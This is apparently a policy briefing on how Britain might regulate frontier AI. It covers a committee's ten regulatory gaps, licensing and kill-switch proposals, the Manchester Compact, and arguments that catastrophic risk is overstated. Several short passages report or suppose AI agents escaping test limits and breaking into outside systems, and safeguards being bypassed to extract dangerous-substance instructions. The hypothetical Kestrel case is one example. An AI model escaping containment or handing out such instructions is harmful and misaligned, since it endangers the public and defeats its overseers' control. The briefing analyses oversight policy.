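- Controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of their own models are too weak.
- Employees who report dangers have too little protection.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. This incident is hard to reconcile with the government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use, because the agents had no customers at the time and a regulator of customers' uses would have had nothing to regulate.

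Access to models has been a problem for longer. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which found that some developers had not let the new institute test their models before release. The committee thought this broke the agreement companies had made at the Bletchley summit, and asked the next government to name those developers. AISI has since tested many more models, but it still depends on developers to invite it.

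Three more gaps concern the decision to release. Developers need not produce evidence that a model is safe, nobody has to verify their claims independently, and the safeguards for irreversible releases are too weak. The last gap matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. On verification, Byrne complained to Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company used AI to keep AI safe (Byrne). A company may have good security reasons to withhold such material from the public, but it has much weaker reasons to withhold it from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

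The remaining three gaps are mandatory incident reporting, a power to restrict or halt a model, and liability for harm. After the Hugging Face break-in, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had complained in September that developers could too easily pass liability on to the businesses using their models.

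A peer recently asked ministers to give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent launches like those of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos. The peer said AISI had found ways around both models' safeguards before their public launch, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released them anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models beforehand, according to Westminster Brief's record of the exchange. Releasing the models after a warning doesn't prove Anthropic was reckless, since testers find some way around the safeguards on most models and the company may have fixed the worst faults. But the decision to release was the company's alone, so the public has no independent decision to examine.

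The committee doubted that any single law could fill all ten gaps, and suggested that five approaches might be necessary together:

- targeted legislation on known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights companies breach;
- criminal offences for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety.

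The committee's preference for the combination is understandable. A criminal offence might deter a fraudster, but it would do nothing about a model that escapes from a test by accident. A general duty to prevent harm would cover the escape and would not need rewriting each time the technology changed, but it would have little effect without someone to enforce it. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the committee is also collecting evidence on a possible global convention in 2027.

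The committee presents all this as good for the economy. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and calculates that the upper figure would be worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that the recent incidents have damaged trust. But the OECD figures cover the possible gains from AI, without estimating how much regulation would add to them. For the committee's argument to hold, a regulator would have to speed up businesses' adoption of AI more than its rules slowed it down. That is plausible for hospitals and banks, which already buy from regulated suppliers, but less obvious for a software start-up.

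### Who should hold the powers

Giving these powers to AISI looks simplest, because it has more than 100 technical specialists and already knows the companies. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament in September called for AISI to have a "statutory footing". Campaigners who ask for this may mean either of two things. Parliament could write AISI's existence and independence into law so that no minister could quietly close it, which would protect the institute but give it no new power over developers. Or Parliament could let AISI demand access and block a launch, as the peer who raised Fable 5 wanted.

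The committee attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and an ability to attract talent, and wants to protect both. That is a reason to put enforcement elsewhere, because an AISI that could fine companies would have a different relationship with them. AISI could go on testing and advising while another body made the decisions and defended them in court.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a different kind of body, an AI Authority that would mainly coordinate regulators. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023, and the Lords passed it the following May, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He brought it back in March 2025 and again ran out of time. The Authority would check that existing regulators took account of AI, look for gaps between their responsibilities, and accredit independent auditors.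 Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have to appoint an AI officer, and anyone training a model would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they had used. This would deal with confusion among regulators, which is a real problem, but the bill gives the Authority no express power to hold back a frontier model.

The strictest of the licensing plans came from ControlAI, a year before it drafted the superintelligence ban. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn AISI into the regulator and require three kinds of licence:

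- A training licence would apply to any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are the basic steps of arithmetic in computing. Applicants would submit plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut down a dangerous system.
- A compute licence would apply to cloud companies and data centres that could perform more than 10^17 of these operations per second. They would track their hardware and check who their customers were.
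- An application licence would apply to developers building products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a model or application to be shut down. The plan also contains prohibitions that no licence could lift, such as those on superintelligence and on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. AISI's letter to Burnham in November confirmed that companies now use AI to build their next models. Read literally, the plan would therefore ban much of today's frontier development, whatever safety evidence a company produced, and leave licensing for weaker models.

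The main designs compare as follows. The second row describes a regulator with the powers to close the committee's gaps.

| Design | Who decides | What triggers a duty | Evidence | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI with enforcement powers | AISI | The planned launch of a frontier model | AISI's own tests | AISI |
| Separate frontier regulator | The regulator, within limits that government sets and defends in Parliament | Training, internal use, release and incidents, above risk thresholds still to be defined | The developer's safety evidence, with independent verification | The regulator |
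| Lord Holmes's AI Authority | Existing regulators, with the Authority coordinating them | Developing, deploying or using AI in business | Training-data records and independent audits | Nobody under the bill itself, though existing regulators keep their powers |
| ControlAI's 2025 plan | AISI as regulator, with an AI Security Board | 10^25 operations in training, 10^17 per second in a data centre, or building on a licensed model | Risk plans, shutdown procedures, hardware tracking and customer checks | AISI by refusing a licence, or the Board by ordering a shutdown |

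Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, makes a more modest case for a single regulator. It would only have to enforce promises companies have already made to test models before deployment and to be open with governments about how they manage risks. He also argues that having one regulator deal with model design could reduce the overall burden of regulation. This seems right for faults in the model itself. If a model outputs dangerous information, it makes little sense for the health, finance and education regulators each to discover it separately. The argument is less persuasive for harms that depend on how a model is used. A model that is safe for drafting letters may still be a bad way to decide who gets a mortgage, and the financial regulator would have to look at that anyway.

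### The kill switch

Most of these designs would apply before a model is released, but the "kill switch" is for emergencies. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centres if necessary, when they threatened national security. He called it a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). Alex Sobel had pursued a similar amendment in the Commons.

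The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, rejected the kill switch idea within days. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes its statement to the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model in the UK would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who takes the danger very seriously, agreed that the switch would do little to protect anyone from superintelligences built in the United States.

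They are right about a model running on American servers. But Clement-Jones's example is a runaway system, and one could run in Britain. If an AI agent in a data centre outside Slough were attacking the electricity grid, it would make sense to shut it down even if the same model were still available in Virginia. A minister with a clear legal power could do that faster than one who first had to find a suitable power in older emergency legislation.

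A stronger objection is that shutting a data centre could do damage, because hospitals, banks and government departments rent space in the same buildings. The government has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024. A power to isolate one customer's machines would be far more usable than a power to switch off the whole site. The operator would need to know which customer was running what, and ControlAI's compute licence would require that sort of record.

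After refusing the switch, ministers tabled their own amendment to the same bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. If she is right, the amendment would fill part of the committee's gap on access, at least where an essential service relies on the model. It would still fall well short of a general requirement to get approval before release.

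### One model under two systems

Suppose a company in Cambridge trains a model called Kestrel, which can carry out long programming jobs without help. At present, the company need not tell the government that training has started. When training ends, staff use Kestrel inside the company to write code for its successor. A Kestrel agent then gets out of a test network and into a supplier's server. If the intrusion exposes personal data and puts people at risk, the data protection regulator must be told within 72 hours, but no AI law requires the company to report the escape itself.

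The company then invites AISI to test Kestrel for three weeks. The testers find that one request in fifty for instructions on making a nerve agent gets past the safeguards. AISI thinks this is serious, but the company thinks the answers add little to what a chemistry graduate could find in a library. A competitor is also about to launch, so the company releases Kestrel on the planned date. From then on, regulators can deal with particular uses. Asked about existential risk, a minister pointed to the rules that already apply at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief, but neither would have delayed Kestrel's launch.

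Now suppose Parliament has closed the committee's ten gaps. The company knows before training what level of risk the government will not accept, and it has to keep Kestrel contained during testing. It has to report the escape, and an engineer who thinks her managers are playing it down has legal protection if she goes to the regulator. Before launch, the company submits its safety evidence, including the one-in-fifty result, for an independent check. The regulator might refuse an open-weight release but allow Kestrel to run on the company's own servers, where engineers can improve the safeguards and cut off abusive users. If somebody is harmed later, the rules on who pays are clearer.

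It matters a great deal what happens if the regulator has not finished its review by the launch date. Under a licensing regime, Kestrel has to wait, so the delay harms the company. If the regulator has only a power to halt, Kestrel can launch unless it is stopped, and the delay might harm the public. The committee's ten gaps do not include the lack of a licence as such, and a power to halt, combined with a duty to submit evidence beforehand, could close most of them. That seems a reasonable compromise for an ordinary upgrade. It is much harder to defend for an open-weight release, because a halt ordered even a day late would achieve nothing.

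### What the British public wants

Polls show strong support for controls of this kind. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI campaigns for both measures. Few people are likely to oppose proof of safety when the question does not mention higher prices or later access. The gap between the two results is more informative, because it suggests that over a quarter of the sample supported a safety test but not a ban.

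A larger survey, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, had a similar result without a campaign group behind it. Of 3,513 UK residents, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public, and 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. This gives some support to the committee's argument about trust, although people who feel more comfortable with a product do not necessarily use it more. Both surveys predate the break-ins of 2026. Neither asked people how much economic growth they would give up for a stricter regime, or whether they would still want a British regulator if American companies responded by launching later in the UK.

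### Objections to a licensing regime

Some opponents object to any central AI regulator. In the June debate Lord Harper, a former Conservative cabinet minister, preferred that existing regulators apply general principles and weigh them against their duties to promote growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament). That works where a regulator already has a reason to look for problems. But no regulator would be clearly responsible for Kestrel's escape from the test network, so Harper's approach would need at least one with a duty to deal with it.

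Others doubt that the state could find the staff. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them, which can pay far more than the civil service. AISI's recruitment shows that a government body can attract good people, but there are so few of them that conflicts of interest arise. Onwurah also asked in the letter how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds AI-related research. A regulator with the power to block a product worth billions would need stricter rules on outside jobs, which would make recruitment even harder. The best way to make good use of scarce experts is probably to let a new regulator commission tests from AISI instead of building a second laboratory.

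Thresholds in law also date quickly. Under ControlAI's plan, the limit for a compute licence is 10^17 operations per second. A hundred Nvidia H100s, a chip that went on sale in 2022, reach that limit, since each performs about 10^15 operations per second in AI training. A data centre of that size, running at full speed, would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to train one model at the threshold for a training licence. The plan would therefore require licences for many small data centres that pose little danger by themselves. A low limit does make it harder to split a training run between several sites, but it also creates a lot of paperwork.

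The training threshold may fail to cover the models it is meant for. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a model that once took 10^25 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^24, well below the limit. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover more harmless models. ControlAI partly anticipated this by combining compute with tests of general intelligence and by applying its prohibitions below the threshold too. A sensible law would use compute only to decide which developers have to notify the regulator, since they can measure it before training begins, and would base every later decision on tests of what the model can do.

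Licences can also protect the companies that already have them from competition. Suppose an application costs £5 million in staff time and outside testing. That is 0.5% of the training budget for a company that spends £1 billion on a model, but 25% for a start-up that spends £20 million. Large developers might then welcome regulation because it holds back smaller competitors. Exempting smaller models would remove most of the burden, and public funding for the tests could remove more. Some would remain, because a small company with an unusually dangerous model should face the same scrutiny as a large one, and that scrutiny will always take a larger share of its budget.

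British customers could lose as well. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of model releases reached the UK later than the United States or not at all, compared with 11% in the EU. She argues that this matters for security, because defenders need the best models to find weaknesses before attackers do. That month researchers had used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. Britain reached 7% without any frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain those delays. If a British regime raised the figure to the EU's level, about four more releases in every hundred would be delayed or withheld. The harm would depend on which releases were affected, and a regulator could reduce it by giving security firms early access while it finished its review.

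The last difficulty is that companies may stop confiding in a tester that can punish them. AISI sees unreleased models partly because the companies have little to fear from it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful agents, while "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow. If any fault AISI found could lead to a ban, a company's lawyers might limit its access to the legal minimum. Some developers may be less hostile than this suggests. Burnham told MPs that people in the industry, worried by the pace of development, had told him that intervention was needed. But he was talking about global guardrails, and a company that wants those may still object to a British official delaying its next launch.

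Aviation offers a partial solution. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash and does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. Pilots and engineers can therefore speak more openly to the investigators. Keeping AISI separate from a frontier regulator could work the same way, but only if Parliament also limited what AISI passed on. Companies would treat AISI as an enforcer, whatever its legal status, if it sent every test result to the regulator. But if it sent none, the regulator might approve a model that the government's own testers knew to be dangerous. The most likely compromise is to keep routine findings confidential and require AISI to report anything above a defined level of danger. That would depend heavily on a definition of acceptable risk, and the lack of one is the first of the committee's ten gaps.

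## The case for testing and international agreement before a British law

Andy Burnham wants governments to agree on common rules for frontier AI before Britain writes its own. He told MPs this on 30 November 2026, three days after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. According to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he said the attack was "enabled using AI tools". Benefit payments continued, but the department took some services offline as a precaution, so people could not make new claims or update existing ones online.

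Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase helps explain what he called "a change in our posture", although he gave no absolute numbers and organisations may be getting better at spotting the use of AI.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will adopt it in a Manchester Compact at the summit Britain is due to host in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" for the agreement:

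- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks. Burnham told MPs that some of these experts might work inside the laboratories.
- Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

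Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at a summit in Miami in December 2026. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before then. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and to companies that want their models independently evaluated. He is setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The £500 million package in the Budget comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of it is for frontier testing.

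The guardrails describe a good outcome but do not specify who decides whether a company has achieved it. For instance, a promise to report incidents quickly means little until somebody defines an incident, sets a deadline and names the body that receives the report. AISI's standards could supply much of this detail.

Liam Byrne, whose committee had published its list of ten gaps less than a fortnight earlier, told Burnham that the principles "echo" many of the committee's own, Byrne's transcript shows. Both lists include incident reporting and independent verification. The main disagreement is that the committee wants British powers now, while Burnham wants international principles first.

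Putting testing and international agreement first leaves a domestic AI bill possible but not promised. According to Business Quarter, Burnham accepted that AI might advance fast enough for governments to need safeguards before the Manchester summit. The only bill mentioned in the Prime Minister's Office statement is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Judging by Burnham's first four months in office, Barker (2026) thinks the timetable could "shift dramatically" (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

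### What changed after January

The government had sounded much calmer on 26 January 2026, when Keir Starmer was prime minister. A minister who was asked about superintelligence in the Lords said that people were still debating how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it. Westminster Brief records that she pointed to the work of existing regulators, such as the data protection regulator's guidance on AI and the medicines regulator's scheme for testing AI medical devices.

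A Liberal Democrat peer who advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI policy asked how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously. He said Labour had promised binding regulation in its manifesto and 18 months later had not even published a consultation. The minister replied that the government did not "speculate on legislation" for future sessions of Parliament.

By November the evidence had changed. AISI had told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding up development. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes growing pressure on ministers after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies had failed to "act responsibly". Around the same time, news organisations reported that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia,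 the United States and Canada.

The people in charge of AI policy had changed too. Burnham's new government disbanded the science department, which had housed AISI. In July, peers demanded clarity about the funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Kanishka Narayan was a junior minister for "AI Opportunities" when he gave evidence in February for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). By the autumn he was minister for AI as a whole and a member of the Cabinet.

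The tone has changed more than the policy. In January the minister had already called cooperation with other countries "critical" and told peers that Britain was coordinating an international network on the science of testing AI. Burnham has moved that work from technical specialists to heads of government, but developers' legal duties have not changed since January.

### Why ministers want to wait

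The best reason to seek agreement first is that developers sell the same models in many countries. If Britain required companies to report incidents within 24 hours, using a British definition, and the G20 later chose a different deadline and definition, Parliament would have to amend the law or leave companies to follow two sets of rules. Burnham told MPs that common guardrails would mean governments were "all talking the same language".

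*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he has also presented Britain as an honest broker. Britain might find that role harder if it had just imposed new duties on American companies. However, acting first can also help a negotiator. Britain passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, seven years before the Paris Agreement, and could then ask other countries to make commitments like those it had already made.

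Ministers' second argument is that existing regulators know their sectors. The medicines regulator understands what happens to a patient when software misses a tumour, and a new AI regulator would have to learn this. But nobody coordinates these regulators, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners and academics also criticised the government's "continued failure" to legislate. Sector expertise is a reason to regulate hospitals' use of AI through the medicines regulator, but it has little bearing on a laboratory training a general-purpose model.

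A stronger argument for delaying a law is that AISI's staff can get into a laboratory sooner by invitation than by legal demand. Most leading developers are abroad, where a British demand might be slow to enforce. Burnham's idea of putting independent experts inside laboratories would require even more trust than such visits do.

A law written too early could also regulate the wrong thing. Rishi Sunak asked in October 2023 how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The European Commission's draft AI law of April 2021, for example, sorted systems mainly by their intended use, which made little sense for a model with thousands of uses. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models.

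But the EU did add them, and passed the law in 2024. Sunak's argument could also justify waiting indefinitely, because AI will keep changing and governments will never fully understand the next version. It justifies caution about detailed technical limits, but it is much less persuasive against a duty to report serious incidents or to let testers see a model, since neither depends on how the model works.

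### Growth and investment

Ministers also worry about the economy. In the January exchange, a Labour peer said that Britain was third in the world for AI investment, and laboratories can expand in other countries if they dislike British rules. The benefits of AI could be large. The OECD estimates that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites, of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, refer to extra growth in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Over ten years they compound as follows:

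- At 0.4 points a year, 1.004^10 ≈ 1.041, so output per hour ends up about 4% higher than it would otherwise have been.
- At 1.3 points a year, 1.013^10 ≈ 1.138, so it ends up about 14% higher.

The committee's figure of up to £400 billion in extra output after ten years corresponds to the second result. The same method gives about £120 billion for the first. Both sums assume that people work as many hours as they would have without AI.

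The OECD's economists combined studies of how much AI speeds up particular tasks with estimates of how many tasks AI can help with and how quickly businesses will adopt it. The high figure requires rapid adoption and more capable AI. The figures do not include the effect of a British frontier law or the cost of a serious accident.

The growth estimates can still give a rough idea of what a bad law might cost. If British rules left every business a full year behind in its use of AI, the country would lose one year's worth of the extra growth, or about £12 billion to £38 billion in annual output, until businesses caught up. But a law aimed at a handful of developers is unlikely to cause such a delay, because an accountant or a hospital could keep adopting the models already on sale while a regulator examined the next one. The estimates are therefore a good reason to avoid long delays to new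 models, but not to reject a law altogether.

Investors may also dislike uncertainty. Another Labour peer suggested in January that the absence of tighter regulation can hold innovation back when everybody expects it. This seems particularly relevant to a government that promised binding rules in 2024 and has not said what they will contain. The minister replied that the government was strengthening existing regulators, but did not address the uncertainty.

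Burnham can also point to the developers who have told him they want intervention, but they have commercial interests in the outcome. Before he appeared before the committee, he had spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. Both run companies that the Compact would restrict, and both would presumably prefer rules that bind their competitors too. They are also among his main sources on how fast AI is advancing. A prime minister with no legal right to the companies' evidence has to judge how urgent regulation is partly from what they choose to tell him.

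### Narayan's claim that Britain already has a ban

At Labour's conference in the autumn, Narayan gave a stranger reason for not legislating. He said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese reports that Narayan's grounds were that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build a superintelligence, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model of the usual kind.

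John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the copyright owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright also offers no protection against a dangerous model whose developer has paid for all its training data.

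A company can also avoid the rule on which Narayan relies by training its model abroad, as the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI showed. Getty claimed that Stability, which makes an image generator, had infringed its copyright by training on its pictures. It dropped that claim because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK.

His point about infrastructure is true for now, but the government is trying to change that. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan aims to increase the country's public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and ministers want private companies to build more data centres. If a shortage of computing power keeps superintelligence out of Britain, ministers will need another safeguard once their growth policy succeeds.

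### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest the government has come to new AI legislation. It strengthens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the rules will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and will face larger fines for breaking the rules.

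This should reduce the damage from AI-assisted attacks, whoever built the AI. But the duties fall mostly on potential victims. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in London and breaks into a water company. The water company would have to report the attack within a day. Building the agent would not by itself require the laboratory to report anything, and the laboratory would not have needed permission to train or release the underlying model. The government's amendment of 19 October might let officials find out from the developer how the incident happened, but ministers have not yet written the detailed rules.

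The bill also leaves out most of central government, including the DWP. When MPs examined it line by line, Narayan said in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* that it did not cover IT providers controlled by public authorities because they already had to follow the government's own cyber-security strategy, which is mandatory for government organisations. Attackers still got into the DWP in November despite that strategy, although Burnham credits a well-rehearsed plan with protecting people's data. The government has now promised an amendment that commits it to review whether the new rules should cover government services, but it has not promised to include them.

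### Problems with waiting

The weakest part of the government's position is that a company can withdraw voluntary access when it matters most. A developer has little to lose by letting AISI test a model that is probably safe. It has much more to lose if an important launch is close and it suspects that the tests will go badly. The many models that AISI has tested do not show what a company would do in that situation. If it refused, the government could criticise it publicly or stop buying its products, but the launch could still go ahead.

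International promises can also be hard to enforce. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies, including Google, pledged to publish information about how they assessed and managed severe risks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking that pledge because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Nobody had the power to decide who was right or to penalise the company.

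The Manchester Compact could turn out the same way. Burnham replies that the four guardrails are only "the start of a conversation", and it would be unfair to expect a finished enforcement system a year before the summit. Even weak agreements can be useful, because they give governments a shared standard and make it embarrassing to fall short of it. But embarrassment works best on companies that care about their reputation in Britain, which are probably not the ones that most need regulating.

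Waiting for the Compact would also delay a law well beyond the date of the agreement. The Online Safety Act took 19 months to get through Parliament, and its first major duties on illegal content took effect 17 months after that. If the G20 agreed the Compact in November 2027 and ministers introduced a bill immediately, a frontier AI law on the same timetable would start to bind developers in November 2030, more than six years after Labour promised it. This Parliament can last only until July 2029, so the law might pass just before a general election and would almost certainly take effect after it.

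Ministers could reply that Parliament moves much faster in an emergency, as when it passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week. But that law mostly gave new powers to existing bodies, whereas a frontier AI regulator would need to recruit specialists and learn how to judge safety evidence. Ministers may also get little notice. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, AISI told Burnham that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might emerge only once the acceleration was under way.

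The government could prepare a law while it negotiates. Like the Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998, an AI Act could contain powers that ministers held back until other countries agreed, in this case on common G20 standards. But such powers may never take effect, as the 1998 offence has not. It would make sense to hold back only the rules that depend on other countries, such as technical standards for a shared testing system. Giving AISI the right to see models and protecting engineers from dismissal for reporting dangers would be useful in Britain even if the Manchester summit failed.

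### The opposition parties

The Liberal Democrats have the clearest commitment to legislation among the larger opposition parties. Their 2024 manifesto proposed a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors, and their peers have repeatedly asked Labour to keep its promise. The Greens' 2024 manifesto called for a precautionary approach, in line with European and other international efforts. Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake has gone further by seeking restrictions on superintelligence.

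Conservative parliamentarians disagree about how to regulate AI. Lord Holmes wants a cross-sector AI bill, while Lord Harper would leave AI to existing regulators. When Holmes made his case in June, he declared that he advises the software company Endava and the law firm Simmons & Simmons, according to Parallel Parliament.

Some of the most immediate pressure comes from within Labour. On 4 December the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, who chairs the technology committee, called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten the encryption that protects the internet (Politics Home, *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair*, 2026). Four days earlier, Burnham had asked MPs for a new conversation about AI.

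## The case that catastrophic risk is exaggerated or distracts from present harms

Many people who want stricter rules on AI have little interest in superintelligence, and some think politicians should talk about it less. Others want few new rules of any kind. Both groups draw on the same three claims: that an AI catastrophe is improbable, that attention to it distracts from the harms AI is already causing, and that talk of it benefits large companies.

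Critics often argue together that catastrophe is unlikely, that attention to it crowds out present harms, and that AI companies profit from warning about it, but each claim needs different evidence. The probability of a catastrophe depends on what AI systems can do and how people use them. To support the second claim, critics would have to show that Parliament or the government neglected present harms because it was busy with future ones. The third depends on who lobbies for which rules, and it could be true even if the danger were real, since a company can profit from an accurate warning.

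### The Lords report of 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) is the fullest parliamentary statement of the sceptical view. The committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston, took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and tried to look three years ahead. It concluded that concerns about existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

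The committee took its scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of possible emergencies, and added existential risk as a separate category.

| Risk | Main examples | The committee's judgement in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term security | Cyber-attacks, terrorist propaganda, child abuse images, disinformation | The most immediate danger over three years, with effects from minor to moderate (at most 200 deaths, or hundreds of millions of pounds) |
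| Catastrophic | A biological or chemical release, destructive hacking tools, failure of critical infrastructure | Not likely within three years, but impossible to rule out (more than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds) |
| Existential | People lose control of AI that far exceeds their understanding | Almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten |

Its reasoning started from the observation that language models were then helping criminals mostly by making existing crimes cheaper. One witness estimated that Russia's disinformation campaign in the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000. The catastrophic scenarios all required more than the models then provided. A terrorist with a model's instructions for a pathogen would still need expertise, materials and probably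 a sophisticated laboratory, and agents that could hack systems across the internet with little supervision did not yet exist.

The committee based its view of existential risk partly on evidence from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the danger seriously. He said that language models could not make and carry out long-term plans, which they would presumably need to do to overcome human resistance. But he also said he could not be certain that researchers would take more than 20 years to fix this. The committee's ten-year judgement was therefore more confident than Russell's testimony. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also suggests that part of the technical basis for that judgement has since weakened.

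The committee's wording is also less reassuring than it sounds. On the standard scale used by British intelligence analysts, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. If the committee meant that, it left a 10% to 20% chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade. It probably did not, because it also called the likelihood a "remote chance", which means 5% or less on the same scale. Either way, ministers could not have worked out from the report how much precaution the risk deserved.

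The forecast about catastrophes has held up better. The three years it covers end in February 2027, and no AI-related event in Britain has come near 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in damage. That is weak evidence about the next three years, particularly as the committee accepted that there were no agreed warning signs. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told it that scientists understood the indicators for a pandemic but had not specified them for the worst AI risks. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked AISI to publish an assessment of how a catastrophe might happen.

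The committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve". Opponents of regulation who cite the report for its scepticism about extinction tend to leave this out. The committee asked for more on testing in February 2024 than Burnham's government has promised since.

When peers debated the report in November 2024, one complained that it gave existential risk only seven of its 259 paragraphs. The committee had hoped that such concerns would decline, but he was "not happy to rely on hope" and compared precautions to fire insurance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

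The insurance argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an event at the bottom of the committee's catastrophic range, with 1,000 deaths and £10 billion in damage:

- The average loss is 10 deaths and £100 million a year.
- British transport planners value preventing a death at a little over £2 million, so the total is about £120 million.
- AISI costs around £66 million a year. It would justify its budget on this ground alone if it cut the risk by a little over half.

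The same calculation would not justify a measure that cost Britain billions of pounds a year. The claim that catastrophe is improbable is therefore a decent argument only against expensive precautions. Supporters of a ban would reply that extinction can't be treated like an insurable loss, since nobody would survive to receive the payout.

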